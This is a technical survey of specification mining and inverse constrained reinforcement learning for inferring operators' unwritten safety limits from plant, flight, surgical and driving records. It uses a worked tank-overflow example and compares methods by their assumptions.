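# Mining Operator Logs from Hazardous Industries for Tacit Safety Specifications

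## Operator records, tacit knowledge and safety rules

Control systems in chemical plants log the valves an operator opens, airliners record their speed and altitude throughout each flight, and surgical robots can save the path of every instrument. For about fifteen years, researchers have searched records like these for safety rules, meaning limits that skilled operators keep to but no manual contains. The general technique is called specification mining. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) defines it as inferring likely properties of a system from observing how it and its surroundings behave. The older way to learn these rules is to interview the operators.

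### Tacit knowledge and why industry wants it

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, in his sense, shows in what a skilled person does, but the person cannot fully put it into words. Explicit knowledge fits into sentences, rules or drawings. Experts leave parts out when they describe their own work, so a record of their behaviour might hold something that an interview would miss.

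*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) tested a version of this idea in maths tutoring. A language model read tutoring conversations and wrote out the steps behind the experts' replies to pupils' mistakes. Novices who trained with those steps came closer to the experts' scores than novices who trained with steps from earlier interviews with expert tutors. The result applies only loosely to control rooms, because tutoring doesn't involve physical hazards and a tutor's reply is already in words.

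Unwritten rules are not always tacit in Polanyi's sense. An operator may be able to state a limit that nobody has asked about, and asking is then much easier than using an algorithm to infer the limit from logs.

Companies most readily mention retirement as the motive for capturing operators' knowledge. Li (2018), in *Process Discovery of Operator Actions in Response to Alarms in Industrial Facilities*, starts by observing that expert knowledge leaves a company with the employee. The trade magazine Food Industry Executive (2026) urges plants to interview senior operators before they automate, arguing that predictive maintenance software performs worse where the most knowledgeable operator has just left. ABB's *How modernizing turns knowledge drain into knowledge transfer* advertises machine-learning software that captures patterns from experienced operators, though ABB sells the control systems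 such software runs on.

Operators' unwritten limits matter more when their jobs are automated, because the system that takes over must observe the same limits. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with language-model agents, the alarm system informs the agents but does not determine how they should respond. A human operator would decide that from experience.

Often there is also no adequate written limit. Bartocci and colleagues note that formal specifications are frequently incomplete or missing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver merging onto a motorway. A short gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but fast, sparse traffic or bad weather calls for a longer one. Most drivers judge the gap without a formula, and it would be hard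 to write one.

### What the records hold and what they leave out

An **alarm and event log** is a plant control system's record of alarms, operator actions and system messages. Each line gives the time, the type of event, and a tag name that identifies the instrument or equipment. Rockwell Automation's *Data displayed in the Alarm and Event Log Viewer* gives two typical examples, a tank-level alarm becoming active and an operator changing a setpoint (the target value a controller is meant to maintain).

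The log covers only what passes through the control system. Li separates the primary actions it contains from secondary actions, such as conversation, that only people with expert knowledge can supply. If an operator phones the upstream unit to ask for less feed, the log may show only an alarm that clears for no visible reason. Records also go missing or appear twice.

These logs are also hard to treat as examples of skilled work because they mix actions operators had time to think about with actions they took while overloaded by alarms. The industry guideline that Li cites sets a benchmark of at most 6 alarms an hour for one operator, but the observed averages were 36 in oil and gas, 54 in petrochemicals and 48 in power generation. Li attributes most incorrect actions to this overload and not to inexperience.

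Plants store sensor readings in a database called a historian. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues worked with the historian of a medium-sized power plant, which held 8,000 signals and recorded about 80 million events a year, including operators' interventions. Yet *Managing the unexpected* (2025) found little research that used such operator data as a possible indicator of process safety.

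Many data historians also compress the readings they store, so the record is less complete than it looks. The common "swinging door" method discards readings as long as a straight line fits all the readings since the last stored one, within a set tolerance. When the line stops fitting, the software stores the last reading that fit and starts again. Control Global's *When real time data that isn't real* points out that a tank filling steadily for eight hours may leave just two points.

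Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, examined an industrial archive in which some signals had been compressed by a factor of up to 94, and the original readings could not be recovered. When they compressed three flow records from BP, the rebuilt signals had a different average and a smaller spread than the originals. They warned that alarm limits calculated from such an archive could be wrong. Rules mined from it could be wrong for the same reason. The problem persists. Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, found that overly aggressive compression hid 35% of brief anomalies in simulated signals. A good operator's quick correction would also look like a brief anomaly, so compression could hide it too.

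Other gaps in the data have causes besides compression. *Data historians turning digital landfills strategic assets* reports that many plants store only one reading a minute and that historians often don't flag start-up or shutdown, when quite different rules may apply. According to *Industrial Text Data Analysis* (2025), leaks, corrosion and failing insulation often go undetected because control actions hide them. For example, if a controller compensates for a small leak by letting in more liquid, the level reading stays flat.

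Shift logbooks, the notes that one crew leaves for the next, can fill some of these gaps. Strelet et al. (2025) list unusual noises, vibrations, odours and signs of corrosion among the things operators report in text. A logbook is also one of the few places where an operator might write down a reason. But the quality of entries varies. At a German-speaking chemical plant, *Generative User-Experience Research for Developing Domain-specific Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) found entries full of abbreviations, with form fields left empty even where the text supplied the information. JPT's *Process safety and operational integrity rely on effective shift handovers* reports reviews in which 80% of facility logbooks were unstructured and missed key information. Yokogawa's *Shift-Handover*, a vendor's article, cites a Singaporean study in which 18% of expected content was missing.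 These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of logbooks and the second is a share of their expected content.

**Flight recordings** contain airspeed, altitude, control positions, engine settings and other measurements, sampled throughout the flight. Airlines routinely analyse them, a practice called flight data monitoring, or FOQA in the United States. The data do not include what the pilots said to each other or saw through the windscreen, and may also lack an air traffic control instruction that explains a late descent.

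**Surgical motion data** give the position and movement of instruments, usually from a surgical robot, and **surgical video** shows the tissue they touch. Of the two, only video can show how close a blade came to an artery, and only if the artery is visible. Neither record contains the surgeon's plan, and the force on the tissue is often missing too.

**Driving trajectories** are the positions and speeds of vehicles over time, measured from a moving car or by cameras above a road. Researchers usually have to guess where the driver was looking and whether they were in a hurry.

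### One safety specification in three forms

A safety specification is a statement, precise enough for a machine to check, of what a system must never do or must always keep true. Take an invented tank that overflows at 100 percent. The pump raises the level by 2 percentage points a minute, and after an operator orders the inlet valve shut, liquid keeps flowing in at the full rate for ten more minutes. An order given at 80 percent comes too late, since the level will rise by another 20 points. The rule for this tank can take three forms:

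- As a plain sentence: the level must always stay below 80 percent.
- As a set of forbidden states, with $h$ for the level in percent: $\{h : h \geq 80\}$.
- As a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about measured values over time: $G_{[0,T]}(h < 80)$.

The set shows what the plain sentence simplifies. The tank overflows at 100 percent, so the states at or above 100 form the failure set. The rule has to forbid some lower levels too, because the valve is slow. Which levels it must forbid depends on the pump. If $q$ is the rise in percentage points per minute, overflow becomes unavoidable once $h + 10q \geq 100$. That threshold is 80 percent at 2 points a minute and 95 percent at half a point a minute. An operator who lets the tank reach 90 percent at the slower rate breaks the plain sentence without risking an overflow.

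In the STL formula, $G$ stands for "always" (some authors draw a box instead). The subscript is a time bound, so with $T$ set to 480 minutes the formula covers one eight-hour shift. The operator $F$, or a diamond, stands for "eventually" and requires a condition to hold at least once within its time bound. The two combine:

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(h > 70 \rightarrow F_{[0,d]}(h \leq 70)\big)$$

With $d$ set to 15 minutes, this means that whenever the level is above 70 percent, it must return to 70 or lower within the next 15 minutes. A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Software can check such formulas directly against stored data, since tools such as *RTAMT* (2025) represent a signal as a list of times and values.

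STL also measures the margin by which a record passes or fails, called robustness. For the first formula, robustness is 80 minus the highest level during the shift, so a peak of 74 gives 6 and a peak of 83 gives −3. Bartocci and colleagues state that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness 6, every signal that stays less than 6 away from it at all times also satisfies the formula. If the archived levels are off by 2 points, a pass by 6 points is therefore still a pass, while a pass by half a point may not be.

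None of this arithmetic can show that 80 was the right number to begin with.

### Limit, habit or equipment effect

Suppose six months of records from the tank never show a level above 62 percent. The formula $G_{[0,T]}(h < 62.1)$ is then true of every recorded shift, and a mining program could return it as a rule. The operators may be respecting a safety limit they learned from an incident years ago, or they may stop near 60 percent because the next batch needs only that much. The equipment may also be the cause, if the pump cuts out at 62 percent or the gauge cannot read any higher.

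The *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023) reports that operators of a particle accelerator said they decide for themselves how finely to tune the equipment when there is no alarm or request from an experimenter. One added that operators are pickier when a shift is slow. Records from quiet shifts could well show a tighter band of settings, a real regularity that would reflect habit rather than danger.

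A convenient response to an alarm can even make a plant less safe. Li describes a tank whose level has risen above its normal range of 50 to 55 percent and lists five responses that clear the alarm. Four of them change the flow through the valve, the pump or both. The other raises the alarm threshold, which silences the warning without lowering the level. Li proposes ranking responses by how long they take, how many steps they need, how often operators use them and the priority of the alarms. Raising the threshold takes one step and clears the alarm at once, so it would do very well on the first two criteria.

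In the plant that *OperAItor* describes, a worsening condition first triggers an alarm, then an interlock (an automatic protective device), and finally a plant stop. If an interlock always acts at the same level, the records will show a sharp boundary there. That boundary is a real safety limit, but an engineer wrote it into the design, so mining it from the records recovers no tacit knowledge.

A faulty sensor is worse, since the boundary may not exist. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, the gauge on one storage tank repeatedly stuck, or "flatlined", and *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) reports that it stuck again after each service visit. On 11 December 2005 the tank overfilled, and the explosions and fires affected more than 2,000 homes and 600 businesses, according to *Buncefield 20 years on*, published by HSE, the British safety regulator. While a gauge is stuck, the rule "the level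 always stays below this value" holds in the record even if the liquid rises above that value.

The log doesn't record the reason for a regularity. Liu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity mathematically. Various combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same expert behaviour, where a constraint is a limit that holds whatever else the operator is trying to achieve. The methods they survey mostly get around this by assuming that the goal is known. If an algorithm assumes the crew wants the tank as full as possible, it will treat a preference for 60 percent as a prohibition on filling it further.

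Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a mined rule is a safety limit. A mathematical proof can establish that a method recovers the true constraint, or that no method could, given assumptions about the operators and their goals, but it can't establish that a real crew meets those assumptions. In a benchmark test, researchers build the constraint into a simulation, so they can check the algorithm's answer against it. Operating records don't come with a known constraint to check against, but they can show that a regularity exists in real work, how far it varies between crews, and sometimes what happened when someone departed from it.

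Interviews can supply the missing reason, at least as the operator understands it. Accident reports, such as those on the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, can show that a limit was real by describing the harm that followed when people crossed it. They can also show that a customary practice was dangerous, even if months of uneventful logs would have made it look like a rule. However, serious accidents are rare, and investigators write about them with hindsight.

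## How algorithms infer a rule from safe behaviour

Most algorithms that look for unwritten limits infer that if an expert passes up an option that would have served the goal better, something probably forbids it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter path, but the expert takes the upper one. An onlooker can guess that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing that a lion is standing on it.

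The onlooker has to know where the expert is going and that the expert wants to get there quickly. If the expert took the upper bridge for the view, the onlooker's guess is wrong.

### From a better option to a forbidden one

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the guess into a strict deduction. A demonstration is a recorded run of a task by a skilled person or a well-tuned controller. The method assumes that the demonstration is safe and that no other safe run does better on whatever the expert tries to minimise, such as time or fuel. Any run that does better must therefore break at least one rule. The algorithm randomly samples these better runs and keeps those that the machine could physically perform.

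It then divides the possible states into cells and looks for a way to mark each cell safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated run must be safe, and every more efficient run must contain at least one unsafe cell. If a more efficient run has only one cell that no demonstration visited, that cell must be unsafe. If it has two, either or both may be unsafe, until a demonstration of another task passes through one of them and shows that the other is unsafe.

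Real experts fall short of the best possible run, so Chou and colleagues also allow demonstrations whose cost is up to a fixed fraction above the minimum. This weakens the deduction. If operators always come within 10 percent of the lowest safe cost and a demonstration has a cost of 110, the best safe run has a cost of at least 100. Only runs with a cost below 100 are then certain to be unsafe. A run with a cost of 105 might be a safe improvement that nobody has thought of.

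### The constrained decision problem

Most later methods describe the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The underlying model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the tank in the previous section, the state could be the level and the inflow, the action a pump or valve setting, and the reward the amount of product stored. A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

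A constrained decision process adds a constraint function $c(s,a)$, which is positive for whatever the operator should avoid and zero otherwise, and a budget $\alpha$. The operator's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \leq \alpha,$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ stands for the expected total of $f$ over a run. With a budget of zero, the policy may never do anything for which $c$ is positive. This is a hard constraint, such as "the level never reaches 80 percent".

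In inverse constraint learning, the observer knows the reward, has demonstrations from someone solving the constrained problem, and has to infer the constraint $c$.

The observer starts with a nominal model that omits the unknown constraints. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic car model that permits speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. The framework treats both limits as constraints, so it doesn't distinguish a rule the driver follows from a limit of the equipment.

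### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

People make poor choices now and then, and a strict deduction would read a prohibition into each of them. Scobee and Sastry use probabilities instead. In their model an expert picks trajectory $\xi$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\xi)$, as long as it avoids the forbidden set $C$:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

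A trajectory that enters $C$ has probability zero. The denominator $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed trajectories, so the probabilities add up to one. The scale of $R$ represents how consistent the expert is. Multiplying all rewards by a large number makes the expert almost always take the best route, while shrinking them towards zero makes the choice increasingly random.

For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent demonstrations, none of which enters $C$, the probabilities multiply:

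$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}$$

The rewards of the demonstrations don't depend on $C$, so a constraint can raise this likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller, which it does by ruling out trajectories with a high reward. The best constraint therefore removes as much probable behaviour as possible without removing any demonstration.

Scobee and Sastry find it one piece at a time:

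1. Calculate how often an expert without the unknown constraint would visit each state, take each action or produce each feature of interest at least once in a run.
2. Drop every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate that the unconstrained expert would have met most often.
4. Recalculate with the new constraint in place, and repeat until another constraint hardly improves the match with the demonstrations.

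The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how closely the predicted routes match the demonstrated ones, and is zero when their frequencies are identical. In the published experiments, the search stops when the next constraint would lower the divergence by 0.1 or less.

Without a stopping rule, the method would forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, because that maximises their likelihood. Scobee and Sastry mention other remedies, such as choosing only from a library of plausible constraints or subtracting a penalty for the size of the forbidden set. Liu and colleagues formulate the method with such a penalty, whose weight the user has to choose. All these remedies involve a judgement that does not come from the data.

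Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle, and the algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares. It found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three free ones. The missed squares had little effect on the predicted walks, because the constraints it had already found made visits to them unlikely. The researchers had first recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle to learn what the walkers were trying to achieve. A chemical plant would seldom have comparable records of work without the hazard, because overfilling the tank was always dangerous.

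### An example with three routes

Suppose an operator can move material by three routes, with costs of 2, 4 and 12, and chooses each route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. In all ten demonstrations, the operator takes the route with cost 4. The table shows the probability of that route, and the log probability of all ten demonstrations, as the algorithm forbids the other routes.

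| Forbidden routes | Probability of the cost-4 route | Log-likelihood of ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | −21.27 |
| Cost 2 | 0.9997 | −0.003 |
| Cost 2 and cost 12 | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding the lower-cost route raises the log-likelihood by about 21.3, which makes the ten demonstrations about 1.7 billion times more probable. Forbidding the higher-cost route as well adds only about 0.003, which makes them about a third of one percent more probable. The stopping rule uses KL divergence, which the first constraint lowers by 2.1 and the second by 0.0003, so the algorithm forbids only the lower-cost route.

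If the expensive route is the deadly one, the demonstrations would look the same as if it were safe, because nobody had a reason to take it. Collecting more demonstrations barely helps. It would take about 9,000 for the evidence against the expensive route to reach even twenty to one, and the stopping rule would still reject the constraint, because KL divergence depends on the proportions of the routes, not the number of runs. Scobee and Sastry saw this effect in a simulated grid, where one of the true constraints banned diagonal moves up and to the left, away from the goal. The algorithm never found that constraint, because an unconstrained expert would hardly ever have moved that way.

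Operator logs contain almost no evidence of a hazard that nobody has a reason to approach. An operator with nothing to gain from opening a certain drain valve will leave it shut whether or not opening it would release toxic gas.

Mistakes about the goal cause the opposite error. Suppose the low-cost route involves a long walk to a hand valve, which the observer's model omits, and the crew would put the route's real cost at 8. They would avoid it without any rule. If the algorithm used a cost of 8, forbidding the route would raise the log-likelihood by only 0.18, and the algorithm would stop before adding any constraint. With the observer's figure of 2, the same ten runs produce a gain of 21.3, so the algorithm reports a prohibition when the crew only dislike the walk.

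A single lapse also hides a real limit from the algorithm. If one of the ten runs had used the route the other nine avoided, the likelihood of all ten with that route forbidden would be zero, so the algorithm could never infer that it was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

### Learning the limit in a loop

The method of Scobee and Sastry needs a finite list of states and full knowledge of how actions change them. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the pair looks permissible. Training alternates between the network and a policy:

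1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy in a simulator and record where it goes.
3. Adjust the network so that it gives the expert's states and actions higher scores and the policy's states and actions lower ones.
4. Repeat, in principle until the policy behaves like the expert.

In the tank example, suppose the reward rises with the level and the crew always stops just short of 80 percent. An early policy might fill the tank to 95 percent. Only the policy visits the levels between 80 and 95, so the network's scores for them drop, and the next policy stops lower. Once the policy also stops just below 80, the network can barely distinguish its behaviour from the crew's. An extra term in the objective pulls all the scores towards 1, which discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

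The early policies break the limit that the procedure is meant to find, so the loop has to run in a simulator, where an overflow does no damage, rather than on a real plant. The learned constraint also applies to each moment separately, so it can represent "the level stays below 80 percent" but not "the level returns to 70 within 15 minutes", unless someone adds a timer to the description of the state.

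The loop still requires that the expert never break the rule. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement by learning limits that hold on average. In the paper's example, a hard constraint limits every run to three units of energy, while a soft constraint lets some runs use more if others use less, so that the average stays within three. Like the loop, the method alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and changing the constraint so that the policies found so far exceed the budget while the expert stays within it.

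A soft constraint, which limits an average, handles noisy sensors and occasional lapses better than a hard one, but it suits many safety rules poorly. A tank that overflows once a year can still have a safe average level. Soft constraints are better suited to quantities that do harm by accumulating, such as wear or emissions, than to thresholds that a single bad run can cross.

### One constraint for many tasks

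An algorithm can infer little about safety from a single task, because the expert visits only a narrow band of states. The remaining states include both dangerous ones and ones that were simply not useful for that task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that common training methods make this worse by adding randomness to the policy so that it explores. A policy with enough randomness eventually visits every state it can reach, so the easiest way to tell it apart from the expert is to forbid everything the expert did not do.

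Their remedy is to use several tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint. A kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They set the problem up as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. For each task $i$ of $K$, a policy player chooses a policy $\pi^i$ that earns as much reward as possible within the constraint. A single constraint player chooses the $c$ that best separates all these policies from the experts. Let $\Delta r_i$ be the extra reward that the expert at task $i$ earns over the policy, and $\Delta c_i$ the amount by which the policy's total of $c$ exceeds the expert's. The game is then:

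$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K} > 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( \Delta r_i + \lambda^i\, \Delta c_i \big)$$

The weight of the constraint against the reward in task $i$ is $\lambda^i$, which increases while the policy for that task still violates the constraint. Setting $K = 1$ gives the single-task version. With more tasks, the constraint player can't forbid a state merely because one expert didn't need it, since an expert at another task may have visited it.

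For the tank, the tasks might be different recipes. If one recipe rewards a full tank and another a fast fill, and crews stop short of 80 percent in both, a common limit becomes more plausible than coinciding preferences. Three recipes that each need only 60 percent would add no evidence of a limit, because crews would have no reason to go higher. Kim and colleagues' condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires the experts to press against it. It also requires as many independent expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, so a tank model with 100 levels and 10 valve settings would need 1,000.

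Kim and colleagues regard recovering the exact constraint as the wrong goal for realistic problems. If two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations give no basis for choosing between them. Under their theory, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and, with enough training, is about as safe. That may be enough for a robot, but deriving a written rule for a control room is harder, because a policy can perform well even if the constraint behind it is wrong in states the policy never reaches.

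All of these methods require a known reward. Lindner and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement with a method, described by Kim and colleagues, that treats any behaviour outside the demonstrations as unsafe and allows the learner only to mix the demonstrated runs in fixed proportions. If the day crew and the night crew each keep within a limit on expected emissions, a plant that alternates between their ways of working does too, because its expected emissions are a weighted average of theirs. This holds whatever either crew was trying to achieve.

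This method, called CoCoRL, mixes old runs, and such a mixture can be safe in a new task and still do it badly. Two differing assessments of how well it carries over to new tasks are therefore compatible. Kim and colleagues object that a learner that can only replay old behaviour may do extremely badly at a new task, while Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, credit CoCoRL with both safety guarantees and transfer to new tasks.

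### Fitting a formula to the records

Specification mining for signal temporal logic usually ignores what the operator stood to gain. An engineer chooses a template, a formula with a blank in place of a number, and a program fills in the blank from the recorded traces. For the tank, the template could be $G_{[0,T]}(h < \theta)$, which means the level $h$ always stays below some value $\theta$.

If the level peaked at 58, 61 and 62 percent in three shifts, the formula is true of all three for any $\theta$ above 62, including 62.1, 80 and 1,000. Records of acceptable shifts can show that a limit is too low, but never that it is too high. Choosing the $\theta$ with the greatest robustness makes this problem worse, because robustness here is $\theta$ minus the highest level, which keeps growing as $\theta$ rises and the rule excludes less.

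A program that learns only from positive examples therefore needs a tightness score, which favours formulas that the traces only just satisfy. Jha and colleagues (2017) built the tool TeLEx around this idea. For the three shifts, a tight fit puts $\theta$ just above 62.

When a template has two blanks, there may be no single tightest answer. One example is the template "whenever the level is above $a$, it returns to $a$ or lower within $d$ minutes". If the worst disturbance on record kept the level above 70 percent for 14 minutes, and above 75 percent for 6 of those minutes, then $a = 70$ with $d = 14$ and $a = 75$ with $d = 6$ both fit tightly. Neither formula implies the other. To choose between them, the measure of tightness has to weigh percentage points against minutes, and the records do not determine the weighting.

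Jin and colleagues mined requirements from closed-loop models, which simulate the controller and the equipment together, so they could also test each formula against new runs. Their procedure fits a tight formula to some traces, searches the model for a run that breaks it, adds that run to the traces and fits the formula again. It stops when the search finds no more counterexamples. A formula mined from logs alone can't be tested this way, because an archive of old shifts can't produce new runs.

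Negative examples would solve the problem more directly. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses them in Quivr, a system that finds driving patterns in traffic video. A user labels a few trajectories as matches or non-matches, and Quivr tries templates with numerical blanks. Changing a number in one direction can only make these templates harder to satisfy, so each example has a boundary value at which its label would flip, and Quivr can discard every value on the wrong side. Quivr calculates the boundary directly rather than by repeated halving, which made this pruning five times faster than the best earlier technique. If several queries still fit, it prompts the user to label more trajectories.

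In the tank example, one shift that an engineer labelled unacceptable because the level peaked at 85 would rule out every $\theta$ above 85. Together with the three good shifts, it would place the limit above 62 and no higher than 85. Routine logs contain many shifts like the good ones and very few labelled unacceptable.

Templates also restrict what a program can find. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, note that most earlier work on learning formulas searched only among templates supplied in advance. Their method learns which orders of steps a task permits, such as visiting a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, and represents them as an automaton, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. To generalise beyond the demonstrations, it merges similar stages. Some mergers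 could allow a dangerous sequence that nobody had performed, so the method enforces safety rules throughout the learning. An engineer has to write those rules beforehand, so the method does not learn the safety specification from the demonstrations.

Template fitting doesn't model the crew's goals, so wrong assumptions about them can't distort the result, but it also can't distinguish a limit from a habit. The tightest value also depends on the most extreme trace. If one careless shift let the level reach 91 percent without an overflow, the mined limit moves to just above 91, no matter how many other shifts stayed below 62.

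### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods try to reduce the danger or waste of collecting data. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to remove the need for unsafe runs. ICSDICE, the earlier method they compare theirs with, learns from a fixed collection of runs without exploring during training, but those runs may include violations. In the standard simulated robot tasks, ICSDICE used 50,000 recorded steps from experts and 200,000 from imperfect policies, whereas Zhang and colleagues use only the experts' steps.

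Their method first learns from the demonstrations how the system responds to actions. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and predicts the result. If the predicted run earns more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of the reward still available afterwards, the method treats it as forbidden. This reasoning follows Chou and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for a perfectly optimal expert. If the predicted run broke no rule, the expert could have followed it, continued as well as possible from there, and earned more reward overall.

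The method also applies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard mathematical test for an optimum under constraints. Roughly, if a change would still increase the reward at the optimum, a constraint must be preventing it. If an expert holds the tank at 79 percent while the reward still rises with the level, some constraint must rule out a higher level. In the simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies broke the hidden limits 35 to 97 percent less often than those from ICSDICE. The weak point, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is predicting what happens away from the demonstrations. A model trained only on safe operation may be wrong about how a plant behaves near an accident, and any such errors carry over into the imagined runs.

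A different approach is to ask the expert for more useful demonstrations. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) keeps a statistical estimate of the constraint and tracks how uncertain it is at each point. It finds the point on the estimated boundary where the uncertainty is greatest, then chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary there. In a simulated quadcopter task, it classified 99 percent of points correctly, compared with 94 percent when the starts and goals were random.

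This directly addresses the problem of the route that nobody is tempted to take, because a well-chosen task gives operators a reason to take it. The method would be reckless on working equipment, because the algorithm selects starting points whose estimated probability of being safe only has to meet a set minimum. In the experiments, that minimum was 0.55 for most points and 0.3 for some. An operator could accept those odds in a training simulator.

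Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, turn the inferred constraint into a safety filter that intervenes during operation. The filter uses a control barrier function $B$, which is positive in safe states. Each safe state must allow some action that keeps $B$ from dropping below zero. For the tank, $B$ could be $100 - h - 10q$, where $q$ is again the inflow in percentage points per minute. This is the room that would remain if someone ordered the valve shut at once. While $B$ is well above zero, the filter lets the ordinary controller act. As $B$ approaches zero, the filter replaces the controller's action with the nearest one that keeps the system safe.

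Training a barrier function normally requires states labelled safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai get these labels from inverse constraint learning. They simulate the ordinary controller, use the current constraint to label the states it reaches, and train the barrier function on them. They then compare the runs filtered by the barrier function with the expert's and use the differences to update the constraint. If learning worked perfectly, the forbidden set would be the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

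Here the algorithm compares the expert's choices with those of the ordinary controller, rather than using a reward as the standard. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that when the expert departs from the controller for reasons other than safety, the algorithm adds the states the expert skipped to the forbidden set. They describe the result as a conservative estimate. Applied to an operator's log, the algorithm would turn the operator's habits into safety rules in the same way.

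SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, estimates the value of each action, meaning the reward to expect from that point on, instead of inferring a constraint. A second network estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. In an unfamiliar state, training penalises any value estimate above that of the most similar demonstrated state, so an unexplored shortcut can't be valued above what the expert did. SafeQIL also applies a penalty equal to the logarithm of the second network's probability. This penalty is −0.7 for a probability of one half and −4.6 for one in a hundred.

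Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL on 40 runs per task, which people recorded with a keyboard in a driving and navigation simulator without committing any violations. SafeQIL committed 30 to 92 percent fewer violations than a learner that ignored safety. Whatever it learns about safety remains inside its value estimates, so an engineer could use the resulting controller but would have no rule to read, check or dispute.

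### What the methods assume

The table lists what each method requires of the expert, the reward and the data. "Known dynamics" means the user can already calculate how actions change the state.

| Method | Expert | Reward | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper runs must be unsafe (Chou and colleagues) | Safe, and within a known margin of the best | Known | Full record of states and actions; known dynamics |
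| Maximum likelihood (Scobee and Sastry) | Roughly optimal, no violations | Known, or learned where the constraint is absent | Finite list of states; known dynamics without chance |
| Alternating loop (Anwar and colleagues) | Roughly optimal, no violations | Known | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Soft constraints (Gaurav and colleagues) | Near-optimal, within the limit on average | Known | Demonstrations and a simulator |
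| Multi-task game (Kim and colleagues) | Safe, not necessarily optimal | Known for every task | Varied tasks with one shared constraint; a simulator |
| Mixtures of demonstrations (CoCoRL) | Safe | Not needed | Runs varied enough to be useful in the new task |
| Tight STL templates | Acceptable in every trace | Not needed | Traces and a suitable template |
| Imagined better runs (Zhang and colleagues) | Safe and locally optimal | Known and smooth | Safe demonstrations only |
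| Active querying (Qiu and colleagues) | Safe, locally optimal and available for new runs | Known | Known dynamics; control over starts and goals |
| Learned barrier function (Yang and Sibai) | Departs from the ordinary controller only for safety | Replaced by that controller | Demonstrations with wide coverage; known dynamics |
| SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros) | Safe | Observed at each step | Demonstrations and a simulator |

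"Locally optimal" means that no small change to the run would improve it without breaking a rule.

The reward is the hardest of these to supply for operator logs. A robot's designer can write down "reach the goal by a short path", but a crew may be weighing output, energy, wear on the pumps and the convenience of the next shift, and the log doesn't record how they weigh them. Gaurav and colleagues say they take the reward as given for simplicity. In a plant, an error in the assumed reward can appear in the output as a constraint.

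Safe demonstrations are easier to obtain in a laboratory than in a plant, because researchers can choose which runs to record as examples. A plant's archive mixes good, careless and lucky shifts, usually without labels. To use Scobee and Sastry's method, someone would first have to pick out the runs that respected the limit, which would require already knowing roughly what the limit was.

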